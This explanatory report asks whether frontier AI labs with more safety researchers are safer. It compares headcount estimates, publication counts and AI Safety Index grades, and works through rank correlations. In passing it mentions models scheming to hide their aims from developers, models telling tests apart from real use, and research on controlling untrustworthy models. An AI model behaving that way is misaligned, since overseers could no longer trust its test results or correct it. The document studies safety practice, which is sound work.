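# Does having safety researchers close by make frontier AI development safer?

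## What would it mean for safety researchers to make a lab safer?

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades AI companies' safety practices, covers those three as well as Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in Europe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the dangers of such models into malicious use, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, which include humans losing control of an AI system; and wider effects on work and human autonomy.

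A safety researcher is someone whose main job is to study or reduce serious harm from AI models. Much of the work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Other safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses (red-teaming), or study what happens inside a model as it computes (interpretability). A lab's safety density is the share of its staff who are safety researchers, and a country's is the share of its AI researchers who work on safety. Both figures are hard to measure because some counts include product moderators and security staff, and companies change how they divide safety from other work. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president.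 After such a merger, different people could reach quite different counts of the lab's safety researchers.

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework of May 2025, for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A framework may also contain a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing a model that passes a threshold without adequate safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found frameworks at twelve companies. Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds,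 and eight gave conditions for halting development. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, four large labs had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

The other document is the system card (some labs say model card), which a lab publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and known risks. A reader checking whether the lab kept its framework's general promises for that model has to start there.

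### Three kinds of closeness

A safety researcher can be close to frontier development by working at the company doing it, by being in the same city or professional network as the developers, or by working in the same country. The researcher has different ways to influence development in each case.

A safety researcher inside the company sees results before outsiders do, builds the tests and filters, and can object in the meeting where managers set a release date. Colleagues may also change their habits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, argues that a safety culture can make it more legitimate for people to raise risks and refuse to proceed. It also warns against treating culture as a component that an organisation can simply add, and a new hire is a component of that kind.

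Researchers in the same city or professional network influence one another through shared ideas and job moves. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its body of AI safety papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, but also from university centres, non-profits and the British government's AI Security Institute. People in these places read one another's work, and people at different companies share some opinions. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found OpenAI employees in San Francisco aligned politically with Anthropic, their direct competitor. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers at several frontier companies leading a revolt against their employers. Both report what employees wanted, but neither establishes that a lab became safer.

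Researchers who merely share a country with a lab may never meet anyone who works there, but they can still advise legislators or staff a government institute that tests models. Any effect would therefore tend to reach all the labs under that government, which makes it hard to detect by comparing labs in the same country.

Influence that spreads between labs causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a lab with few safety researchers copies its tests from a nearby lab with many. The two labs will look alike, so comparing their staff counts will make it seem that safety researchers have no effect, even though both labs have the tests because of them. A small difference between neighbouring labs is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

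### The chain from staff to avoided harm

The hypothesis matters to people choosing jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, lists the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the reasons to join one. But the essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no lab has a workable plan for aligning smarter-than-human AI, and that one more researcher would not improve the odds much, even one who resisted the company's incentives. Both sides could agree that safety researchers do good research, but they disagree about how far-reaching its effects are.

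Seven links connect hiring a safety researcher to preventing a disaster. The table uses the example of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

| Link | In the example | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | The lab hires people to work on biological misuse | Job titles and the lab's own counts |
| Research | They build a test of how much the model helps a novice | Papers and blog posts |
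| Written policy | The lab makes a result on that test a capability threshold | The safety framework |
| Policy followed | The lab runs the test on each new model and applies the safeguards | System cards, in part |
| Decisions changed | A bad result delays a release that managers wanted | Little, unless someone involved speaks |
| Model behaviour | The released model withholds the dangerous steps | Outside tests and incident reports |
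| Harm avoided | A person who would have built the weapon fails | Almost nothing, since the event never happened |

Evidence gets scarcer down the table, but each link needs its own evidence, because an early link can hold while a later one fails, and a later one can hold without the earlier ones. For example, a company can apparently write a respectable policy on risk without many safety researchers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on several criteria, including how well they build awareness of risk into daily work. On that criterion, eight scored 10% or lower, while xAI and Anthropic both scored 50%. About seven months later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

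Even a long publication list provides very little evidence about harm outside the laboratory. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 93.8% used automated metrics as evidence, but only 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. The count covers the whole field and excludes labs' private work, so it cannot show that lab research is useless.

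Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's stated principles or policies and its day-to-day practice (*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, 2025). In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe a subtler form, in which staff do carry out the policy but the policy is only loosely connected to the result. A lab could run every test in its framework and still miss the danger because the tests measure the wrong thing. Earlier theorists, whom Ali and colleagues follow, expected this form to be common where outcomes are hard to measure and where insiders champion an outside cause, and safety research at a frontier lab fits both conditions fairly well.

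Ali and colleagues also looked for decoupling in practice by interviewing 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They found that policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Colleagues were usually friendly to ethics staff, but product launches usually took priority over ethics work. The sample is small, many of the people the team approached declined to talk, and ethics staff at large technology firms in 2022 are a different group from frontier safety researchers in 2026. Still, these companies had hired ethics staff and published principles, and much of the evidence about frontier labs shows only that they have taken similar steps.

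Checking whether a lab follows its policy is hard. Bengio and colleagues note that there are few outside assessments of compliance, little public information and no standard external audit. Policies also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, so an observer has to work out which one applied at the time. Labs' decisions are even harder to observe, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), outsiders know far less about how labs decide to use a new model internally than about how they decide to release one. Even good behaviour in a test is imperfect evidence because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

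Even if each of the six steps from one link to the next succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed with probability 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or about one time in four. The numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent. The chain is the usual route, but some researchers with direct access to training skip steps. For example, an alignment researcher whose training method is used directly in the next model changes its behaviour without a written policy.

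### Four other explanations for a correlation

If labs with higher safety density turn out to have better safety records, the researchers might be the cause, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

One is the selection effect: cautious companies attract safety researchers, who then get credit for caution that was there before they came. The advice that such people receive encourages exactly this. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* tells readers to be discerning about the company as well as the role, and to be willing to leave. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported the coming exit of a senior OpenAI safety and policy executive after several former colleagues had moved to Anthropic. If staff move because they already think Anthropic safer, safety density rises at one company and falls at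 the other before either has changed a single practice. (They may of course move for the money.)

A lab's money and size could also explain why it has both more safety researchers and more safety testing. Testing whether a model helps novices with biological weapons can mean paying biologists to write questions and running controlled trials with human participants, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rich lab can afford both the trial and the safety researchers, and it might have run the trial even with few of those researchers. Dividing safety staff by total staff corrects for this only in part, since a trial costs about the same at a company of one thousand people as at one of fifty thousand.

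Law and public pressure can also push labs toward safer practice, whatever their staffing. California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Because the law applies to the companies with the most money, the effects of regulation and wealth are hard to separate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over fears of human extinction, with chief executives' calls for a slowdown adding to it. That pressure bore on every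 lab, including those with hardly any safety staff. But a lab researcher helped to start it, so public pressure in this case is partly a way that having researchers inside labs could make them safer, rather than a fully separate explanation.

The last possibility is that the people who grade labs on safety share the researchers' views about what safety consists of. Three of the seven panellists behind the AI Safety Index lead or helped to found bodies that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* treats as part of the AI safety field. The Future of Life Institute chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but it acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgments. The index also counts published safety research as an indicator, so a lab can gain credit for having researchers without anyone assessing what they achieved. The shared views may well be correct, but a good grade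 based on them is not independent confirmation that the researchers made the lab safer.

Banking shows how much these distinctions can matter. An earlier study of American banks had linked stronger risk management to lower risk. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used a change in the law to test whether risk oversight caused the reduction. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. The economists compared banks that the law forced to comply with banks that had already complied, before and after the change, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Across 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, they found no reduction in risk that they could attribute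 to the committees or the officers. Risk did fall after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the new officers appear effective.

The parallel has limits. A chief risk officer is one executive, whereas a safety team may build the safeguards itself. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having an officer, and their result applies to banks near the thresholds. Frontier AI has no comparable experiment. SB 53 requires documents and reports, but it does not force otherwise similar labs to hire different numbers of safety researchers.

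### What would count for and against

With only nine graded companies and four rival explanations, even a strong correlation won't settle the question. Better evidence would come from the later links and from changes within a single lab. The hypothesis would gain support if managers delayed or altered a release they had meant to go ahead with after safety staff objected. It would also gain support if a lab's practices tightened after safety researchers arrived and loosened after they left, while its leadership, its finances and the law stayed much the same, or if labs with more safety researchers did better on identical outside tests than similarly wealthy labs under the same rules. For countries, the corresponding evidence would be a rule or institution that local safety researchers brought about and that changed what labs did.

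Several findings would count against the claim that safety researchers make a lab safer. Labs with many safety researchers might prove no safer than other labs of similar size. A lab might lose most of its safety researchers and carry on testing and delaying models as before. Managers might overrule safety staff whenever acting on an objection would be expensive. Safety researchers might even make a lab less safe. Dobbin (2017) argues in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that appointing chief risk officers made banks less safe by leading trading managers to police their own risks less.

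Frameworks, papers and panel grades deserve less weight than any of these, because they come early in the chain or depend on graders close to the field. Raw incident counts can also mislead, since a lab that looks harder for incidents or discloses more of them will record more (a detection effect). The public record looks the same whether safety staff quietly stopped a release or managers quietly ignored an objection, so a lack of information about a lab's internal decisions doesn't support either side.

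## How many safety researchers does each lab have?

When the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies in 2026 how many people work on their technical safety teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave no numbers. Outsiders' counts for OpenAI range from 15 people to about 200, and which lab has the most safety researchers depends on the count.

### Fifteen people or two hundred

The larger figure comes from a Bloomberg column published on March 18, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which made "a rough estimate" of how many people at the leading labs work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news-curation site, gives the numbers as about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Mentat puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.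 If those figures belong to the same tally, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have roughly 170 between them.

Mentat says that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" is undefined. It also notes that the figures are behind a paywall, so the column itself may explain more. The definition matters because alignment research, red-teaming, content moderation and policy work are different jobs, and a lab might employ many people in one and few in another.

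The smaller figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey of the whole field that lists 70 technical safety organisations. It gives staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. It estimates 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, and has no entry for xAI. The author says he included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then settled each number by what he calls "an intuitive guess".

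One count of OpenAI's safety staff is about thirteen times the other. Some of the gap comes from which jobs count. The survey lists governance staff separately, and adding OpenAI's 10 brings its total to 25. Some of the gap is probably undercounting. One reader noticed that the survey's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the current ones might need to rise by 50–100%. The author attributed part of the rise to a change in his model, but agreed that he could be underestimating Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's team had already passed 40. Doubling OpenAI's 25 to 50 would still leave the other count four times as high. The survey dates from September 2025, so six months of hiring may explain a little more. The rest are probably people a strict count leaves out, such as engineers who build product safeguards, moderators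 and additional policy staff, though this is a guess without a breakdown of the 200.

Olson's broader definition raises the labs' figures very unevenly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have 70 people in the survey and about 170 in Olson's tally, roughly two and a half times as many, while OpenAI's figure is thirteen times as high in the tally. This moves OpenAI from last of the three labs in the survey to first in the tally, with more safety staff than the other two combined. OpenAI may employ unusually many people on product safeguards, or the two counters may have used different criteria for safety staff at different companies.

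*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts only people at organisations or teams that call themselves safety teams, a further weakness of strict counts that readers raised in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the survey. Its author gave the example of a researcher who splits time between ordinary model evaluation and new alignment methods, and who would not be counted at all. Labs probably have many such people. Gaps in the table can also be accidental. A reader pointed out that the governance list covered Google DeepMind but not the other frontier labs; the list now has 10 people for OpenAI, but still no entry for Anthropic.

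### What the labs told the Future of Life Institute

The Institute's question was better designed than either count. The Institute asked each company to name its technical safety teams, separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research, and give the number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. Honest answers would have settled most of the disagreement above.

Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number. It reported 10 or more technical staff in a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and work on scheming (a model hiding its aims from its developers). Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team and safeguards, and said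 there were more. Meta named two teams. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not take part.

The field survey's count of 15 safety researchers at OpenAI looks too low, even on a strict definition. OpenAI lists eight subteams and projects, so 15 people would be fewer than two for each, and nearly all of the eight do the kind of technical safety research the survey was meant to include. OpenAI probably has well over 15 safety researchers and, if Olson's tally includes moderators or policy staff, fewer than 200.

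Z.ai's answer is close to the field survey's figure for OpenAI, but this doesn't show that the two labs have safety teams of similar size. Z.ai counted people who do product safety, many of whom the survey would have left out at OpenAI. Even if the definitions matched, neither number is precise enough for the comparison.

### Dividing by total staff

A lab with twice as many employees might be expected to have twice as many safety researchers, so safety density (safety researchers as a share of total staff) seems a fairer comparison than headcount. Total staff is easier to find than the number of safety researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*). OpenAI had double that, about 4,000 (Olson, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, an excerpt from the same column).

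If OpenAI has 200 safety staff, its safety density is about 5%. Anthropic would need 100 to match that, which is possible because the tally counts about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. The field survey's figures put the density at 2% for Anthropic (40 of 2,000) and just under 0.4% for OpenAI (15 of 4,000). Depending on the source, then, Anthropic's safety density is about five times OpenAI's or may be lower.

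Total staff figures are also hard to compare, because labs differ in what other work their employees do. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers the labs' open positions in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before. Google DeepMind advertises few such jobs, since Google's existing sales staff sell its models. Its density will therefore look higher than that of a lab with an identical research group and its own sales force. xAI had 27 openings for work on human data and apparently keeps its data labelling in-house, which lowers its density by adding to its total staff.

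Density can also fall without anyone leaving. Mentat notes that, three days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount within the year. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, its density would drop from 5% to about 2.5%. Going by its open roles in March, more than a quarter of the new hires would sell software or help customers adopt it, so it is doubtful whether such a drop would make the lab less safe. Safety staff as a share of research staff would be a more useful figure, since safety teams have to keep up with researchers' work. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but they did not separate safety research from the rest. They also warn that an advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

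Job advertisements show that any single count of safety researchers quickly goes out of date. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, written around 2025, reported that safety-relevant postings had fallen at OpenAI over the previous year and risen at Google DeepMind. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that by July 2026 labs were looking to strengthen their safety teams, and that OpenAI was offering a specialist in biological and chemical risks a base salary of up to $445,000. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings, from which someone could work out how demand for safety staff has changed, but not how many either lab has.

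### Counting publications

Publications have public dates, so counting them avoids some of these difficulties. The Future of Life Institute's list covers technical research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. It leaves out system cards, research on making models more capable, and papers on hallucinations (a model's confident false statements). Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the entries up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, a project that evaluates labs' safety practices. The Institute extended the list to the end of May 2026 and added five companies.

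| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to May) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's lead depends on 2025. Google DeepMind published the most in 2023, and OpenAI narrowly did in 2024. Without 2025, Google DeepMind would lead Anthropic by 31 to 26. The totals also aren't adjusted for company size. Anthropic has half of OpenAI's workforce and has published far more per employee, though this difference in visible output may partly reflect how readily the two companies publish.

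Anthropic falls from first to third when the labs are ranked by safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Between 2019 and mid-2026, these conferences accepted 2,328 papers that a language model classified as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Of these, 107 have at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic.

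Co-authorship explains only part of the change. A paper that a university group wrote with one Google DeepMind colleague counts towards the 107. Counting only papers that Google DeepMind led reduces its total to 42, which is still more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The longer period can't explain the whole change either, since the conferences accepted only 114 safety papers before 2023.

The counts also depend on the choice of venue and subject. Conference figures exclude blog posts, reports and papers that nobody submitted, and Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on its own websites. Some of the subjects it studies rarely appear at conferences. Its fellowship programme covers AI control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy model from doing harm) and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). The conferences accepted nine papers on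 AI control and five on model organisms, compared with 298 on adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail). Much of the robustness work need not concern extreme risks. The conference count probably favours labs whose safety research resembles academic machine learning, while the Institute's list favours labs that write about catastrophe.

A third approach measures the share of a lab's published research that is about safety. For *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's publications index, then used a language model to classify each one by title as safety or non-safety. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic by their current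 output alone might rank them equally.

Readers found serious faults in this comparison. The collection missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which had more than a dozen safety posts that were not on the company's main research page. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its frontier models, which lowers its safety share. And labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of public work is weak evidence of its share of all work. Finke had already conceded that it was doubtful how well the measurement reflected the thing of interest. The falling share at Anthropic is also compatible with the Institute's list, where the company's yearly safety publications rose from 7 to 20 between 2023 and 2025, because its product announcements may have grown faster.

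### Which differences survive

Anthropic ranks first in the field survey and in the Institute's publication list, OpenAI in Olson's tally, and Google DeepMind in the conference count. The ranking of these three labs by the size of their safety effort depends on the method used, and so does their ranking by density.

All three labs have more safety researchers than xAI on every estimate. The lowest estimate for any of the three is 15 people, at least five times the highest for xAI, and xAI has no publications on the Institute's list. Company size cannot explain the difference. With three safety staff, xAI would match OpenAI's 5% only if it employed about 60 people in total, and it was advertising nearly half that many jobs in human data alone. To match the field survey's much lower share for OpenAI, it would need to have about 800 employees. Meta falls between xAI and the three labs, with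 five technical safety staff in the 2025 survey and nine publications.

The evidence on the remaining companies is thinner. Alibaba Cloud has some safety staff, since it has published four safety papers and the Institute describes safety work by the company's model and security teams. For DeepSeek and Mistral, almost the only evidence is that they have no papers on the list. That is weak evidence, because Z.ai has none either but has at least ten safety staff, which could be a respectable share of a small company. The field survey lists none of the four, but one of its readers suggested checking Chinese research institutes for organisations it had missed.

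Anyone comparing safety records can therefore treat OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as labs with many safety researchers and xAI as a lab with almost none, but can group DeepSeek and Mistral with xAI only provisionally. It isn't known whether Anthropic or OpenAI has more safety researchers, so any difference in how safely the two behave can't yet be attributed to a difference in those numbers.

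## Do labs with more safety researchers get better safety grades?

In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the three labs with many safety researchers took the top three places, and xAI, which has almost none, came seventh of nine. Across all nine companies, the rankings by safety publications and by index score have a high correlation of about 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation is little help in judging which of the top three is safest, and some of it may reflect how much the labs publish rather than how safely they behave.

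### How the panel grades the labs

Staff at the Future of Life Institute first gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a lab lets outsiders test a model before release or has a policy to protect whistleblowers. They stopped collecting on June 3, 2026. Most of the evidence was public, including system cards, papers, test results and news reports. Five of the companies also answered the Institute's survey.

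Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave the companies letter grades. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four) and information sharing (ten). Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and they decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. Grades convert to points on a scale from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F, with smaller steps for pluses and minuses. A domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

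The reviewers graded against fixed standards, so all nine labs could have done well, but none scored above a C+. The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a company's grade.

### Working out the correlation

Paper counts are a poor measure of how many safety researchers a lab has, but they are the only measure available for all nine labs. The table shows each lab's rank by papers, its rank by score, and the square of the difference between the two. Four labs have no papers on the list and tie for places six to nine, so each gets the average rank of 7.5.

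| Lab | Safety publications | Rank | Overall score | Rank | Squared difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| Meta | 9 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 7.5 | 0.88 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 7.5 | 0.65 | 7 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 7.5 | 0.47 | 8 | 0.25 |
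| Mistral | 0 | 7.5 | 0.33 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Total | | | | | 12 |

The usual shortcut for Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 12 / (9 × 80) = 0.90, but it is exact only when there are no ties. The exact version also needs the spread of each set of ranks, meaning the sum of their squared distances from the average rank. For nine untied ranks the spread is (9³ − 9) / 12 = 60. A four-way tie reduces it by (4³ − 4) / 12 = 5, so the spread is 55 for publications and 60 for scores. The correlation is then:

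(55 + 60 − 12) / (2 × √(55 × 60)) = 103 / 114.9 ≈ 0.90

Randomly shuffling the scores among the nine companies would produce a figure this high less than one time in a hundred. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the companies are not a random sample.

More than half of the total squared difference behind the correlation comes from Z.ai, which has no papers on the list but told the Institute that it had at least ten technical safety staff. Z.ai may fit the pattern badly only because its papers don't reflect the size of its safety staff. It also scored just 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, and if the two had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.94. The lower places aren't stable either, since xAI was fourth in the previous edition.

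The correlation also doesn't depend much on the order of the top three. Anthropic leads on both measures, but Google DeepMind has more papers than OpenAI and a lower score. The count of papers at the main machine-learning conferences puts Google DeepMind first, OpenAI second and Anthropic third, the reverse of the panel's order. If the three are ranked that way and the other six stay where they are, the correlation is still 0.84. The original correlation of 0.90 is high mostly because the three labs that publish a lot of safety research scored above 2 and the other six scored below 1.4.

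### When the grades count the research

The comparison is partly circular, because the number of safety publications is one of the four indicators for existential safety. Another is support for outside safety researchers through mentoring, money and access to models, and a lab with no safety researchers of its own would struggle to provide the mentoring. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers found that none of the top three labs had an explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI, and the three scored higher than the others on existential safety only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers.

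In the safety-framework domain, reviewers slightly raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because both companies have dedicated safety teams, even though neither has published a safety framework.

One can check how much this matters by subtracting both domains, existential safety and safety frameworks, from the totals. The letter grades give a range for each lab's score in each domain (a C+, for instance, means at least 2.3 and less than 2.7). Wherever the exact scores lie within those ranges, the top four labs keep their places, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud stay ahead of the last three. The only possible changes are that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places or that the last three change order, which makes no difference because none of them has any papers. The correlation would be 0.90 or 0.94, so the direct credit for research and safety teams can't be producing it.

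The effect of disclosure is harder to remove. A lab that publishes safety papers probably also publishes test results, policies and descriptions of how its models should behave, and reviewers can give credit only for what they can see. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to take companies' official reports as true.

### Grades for current harms

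The current harms domain is a better test because it concerns results more than documents. Its indicators, none of which measures research, are four sets of safety benchmarks, plus protection against users who strip out a model's safeguards, watermarking, user privacy, serious incidents and military use.

Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI and Mistral an F. With ties averaged as before, the ranks are 1 for Anthropic, 2.5 for the next pair, then 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. The squared differences from the publication ranks add up to 19. Z.ai contributes 9 of this by doing better than its lack of papers would predict, and Meta contributes 6.25 by doing worse. The four pairs of tied grades reduce the spread from 60 to 58:

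(55 + 58 − 19) / (2 × √(55 × 58)) = 94 / 113.0 ≈ 0.83

The correlation is a little weaker than for the overall scores but still strong. The grades may not be fully independent of research, though, because every reviewer received the complete evidence file. Someone grading a lab's current harms could also see how many safety papers it had published, and a good impression of a lab in one domain can influence its grade in another.

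The benchmarks avoid this problem because no panel member scored them. The Future of Life Institute gives benchmark results for every lab except Meta. The next table shows how closely each ranking of the other eight labs matches their ranking by publications.

| Ranking of the eight labs | Correlation with publications |
| --- | --- |
| Panel's grades for current harms | 0.91 |
| HELM Safety (refusing harmful requests, avoiding bias) | 0.66 |
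| TrustLLM (truthfulness, privacy, fairness and other traits) | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety benchmarks (honesty, resisting misuse and others) | 0.51 |
| AIR-Bench (refusing requests that break laws or company policies) | 0.20 |

All four correlations are positive but much weaker than the one for the panel's grades. On AIR-Bench, Z.ai, which had no papers, came first, while Google DeepMind, which had 40, tied for sixth.

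These four figures are rough. Seven of the eight labs scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on TrustLLM, so tiny differences decide their ranks. On HELM Safety, Google DeepMind's average appears to leave out one of the five tests, where the table lists its score as zero. Including that zero would lower the correlation from 0.66 to 0.37.

There are two plausible reasons why the panel's grades follow publications more closely than the benchmarks do. The labs that publish most may do better on the other five indicators, such as incidents and privacy, or the reviewers may have given well-known safety labs the benefit of the doubt. The individual grades might help settle this, but they are confidential.

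### Does the panel share the labs' priorities?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, warned of AI dangers at a United Nations conference the week the index came out. Another reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the Institute's page for the index. Good grades may therefore partly reflect views that the reviewers share with the labs' safety researchers.

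The grades are based on public evidence. The Future of Life Institute publishes the material it gave the reviewers, so a company can point out errors. Some of the facts leave little room for opinion, whatever someone thinks about the risk of extinction. For example, four of the nine labs have no safety framework.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because someone still had to choose the 37 indicators, and the reviewers chose the weights. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A panel that cared mainly about jobs or copyright would have looked for other things.

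Even so, the panel's worries about catastrophe don't explain the ranking. Those worries matter most in the existential safety domain, and removing that domain leaves the top four in the same order. The reviewers also didn't flatter the labs' safety researchers. One argued at length that interpretability, which Anthropic specialises in, was inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another judged that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The reviewers could still have favoured some labs while criticising all of them, but their criticism makes simple favouritism less likely.

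Mistral, which came last, made a different complaint, telling Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). It said its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. Reviewers did have reason to mark such companies down on one indicator, since users who have the weights can remove the safeguards. But open weights also earn credit for user privacy in the index, because customers can run the model on their own machines. Z.ai releases the weights of its best models too, and it scored more than twice as much as Mistral. Mistral also had the worst average on all four sets of benchmarks. Those tests may miss controls that customers add later, so the complaint is partly fair, but it can't explain the whole gap.

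### Two other ratings

If the ranking were due to the panel's outlook or the choice of indicators, other people using different criteria should rank the companies differently. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI left out research papers and system cards, partly because some companies publish far more than others.

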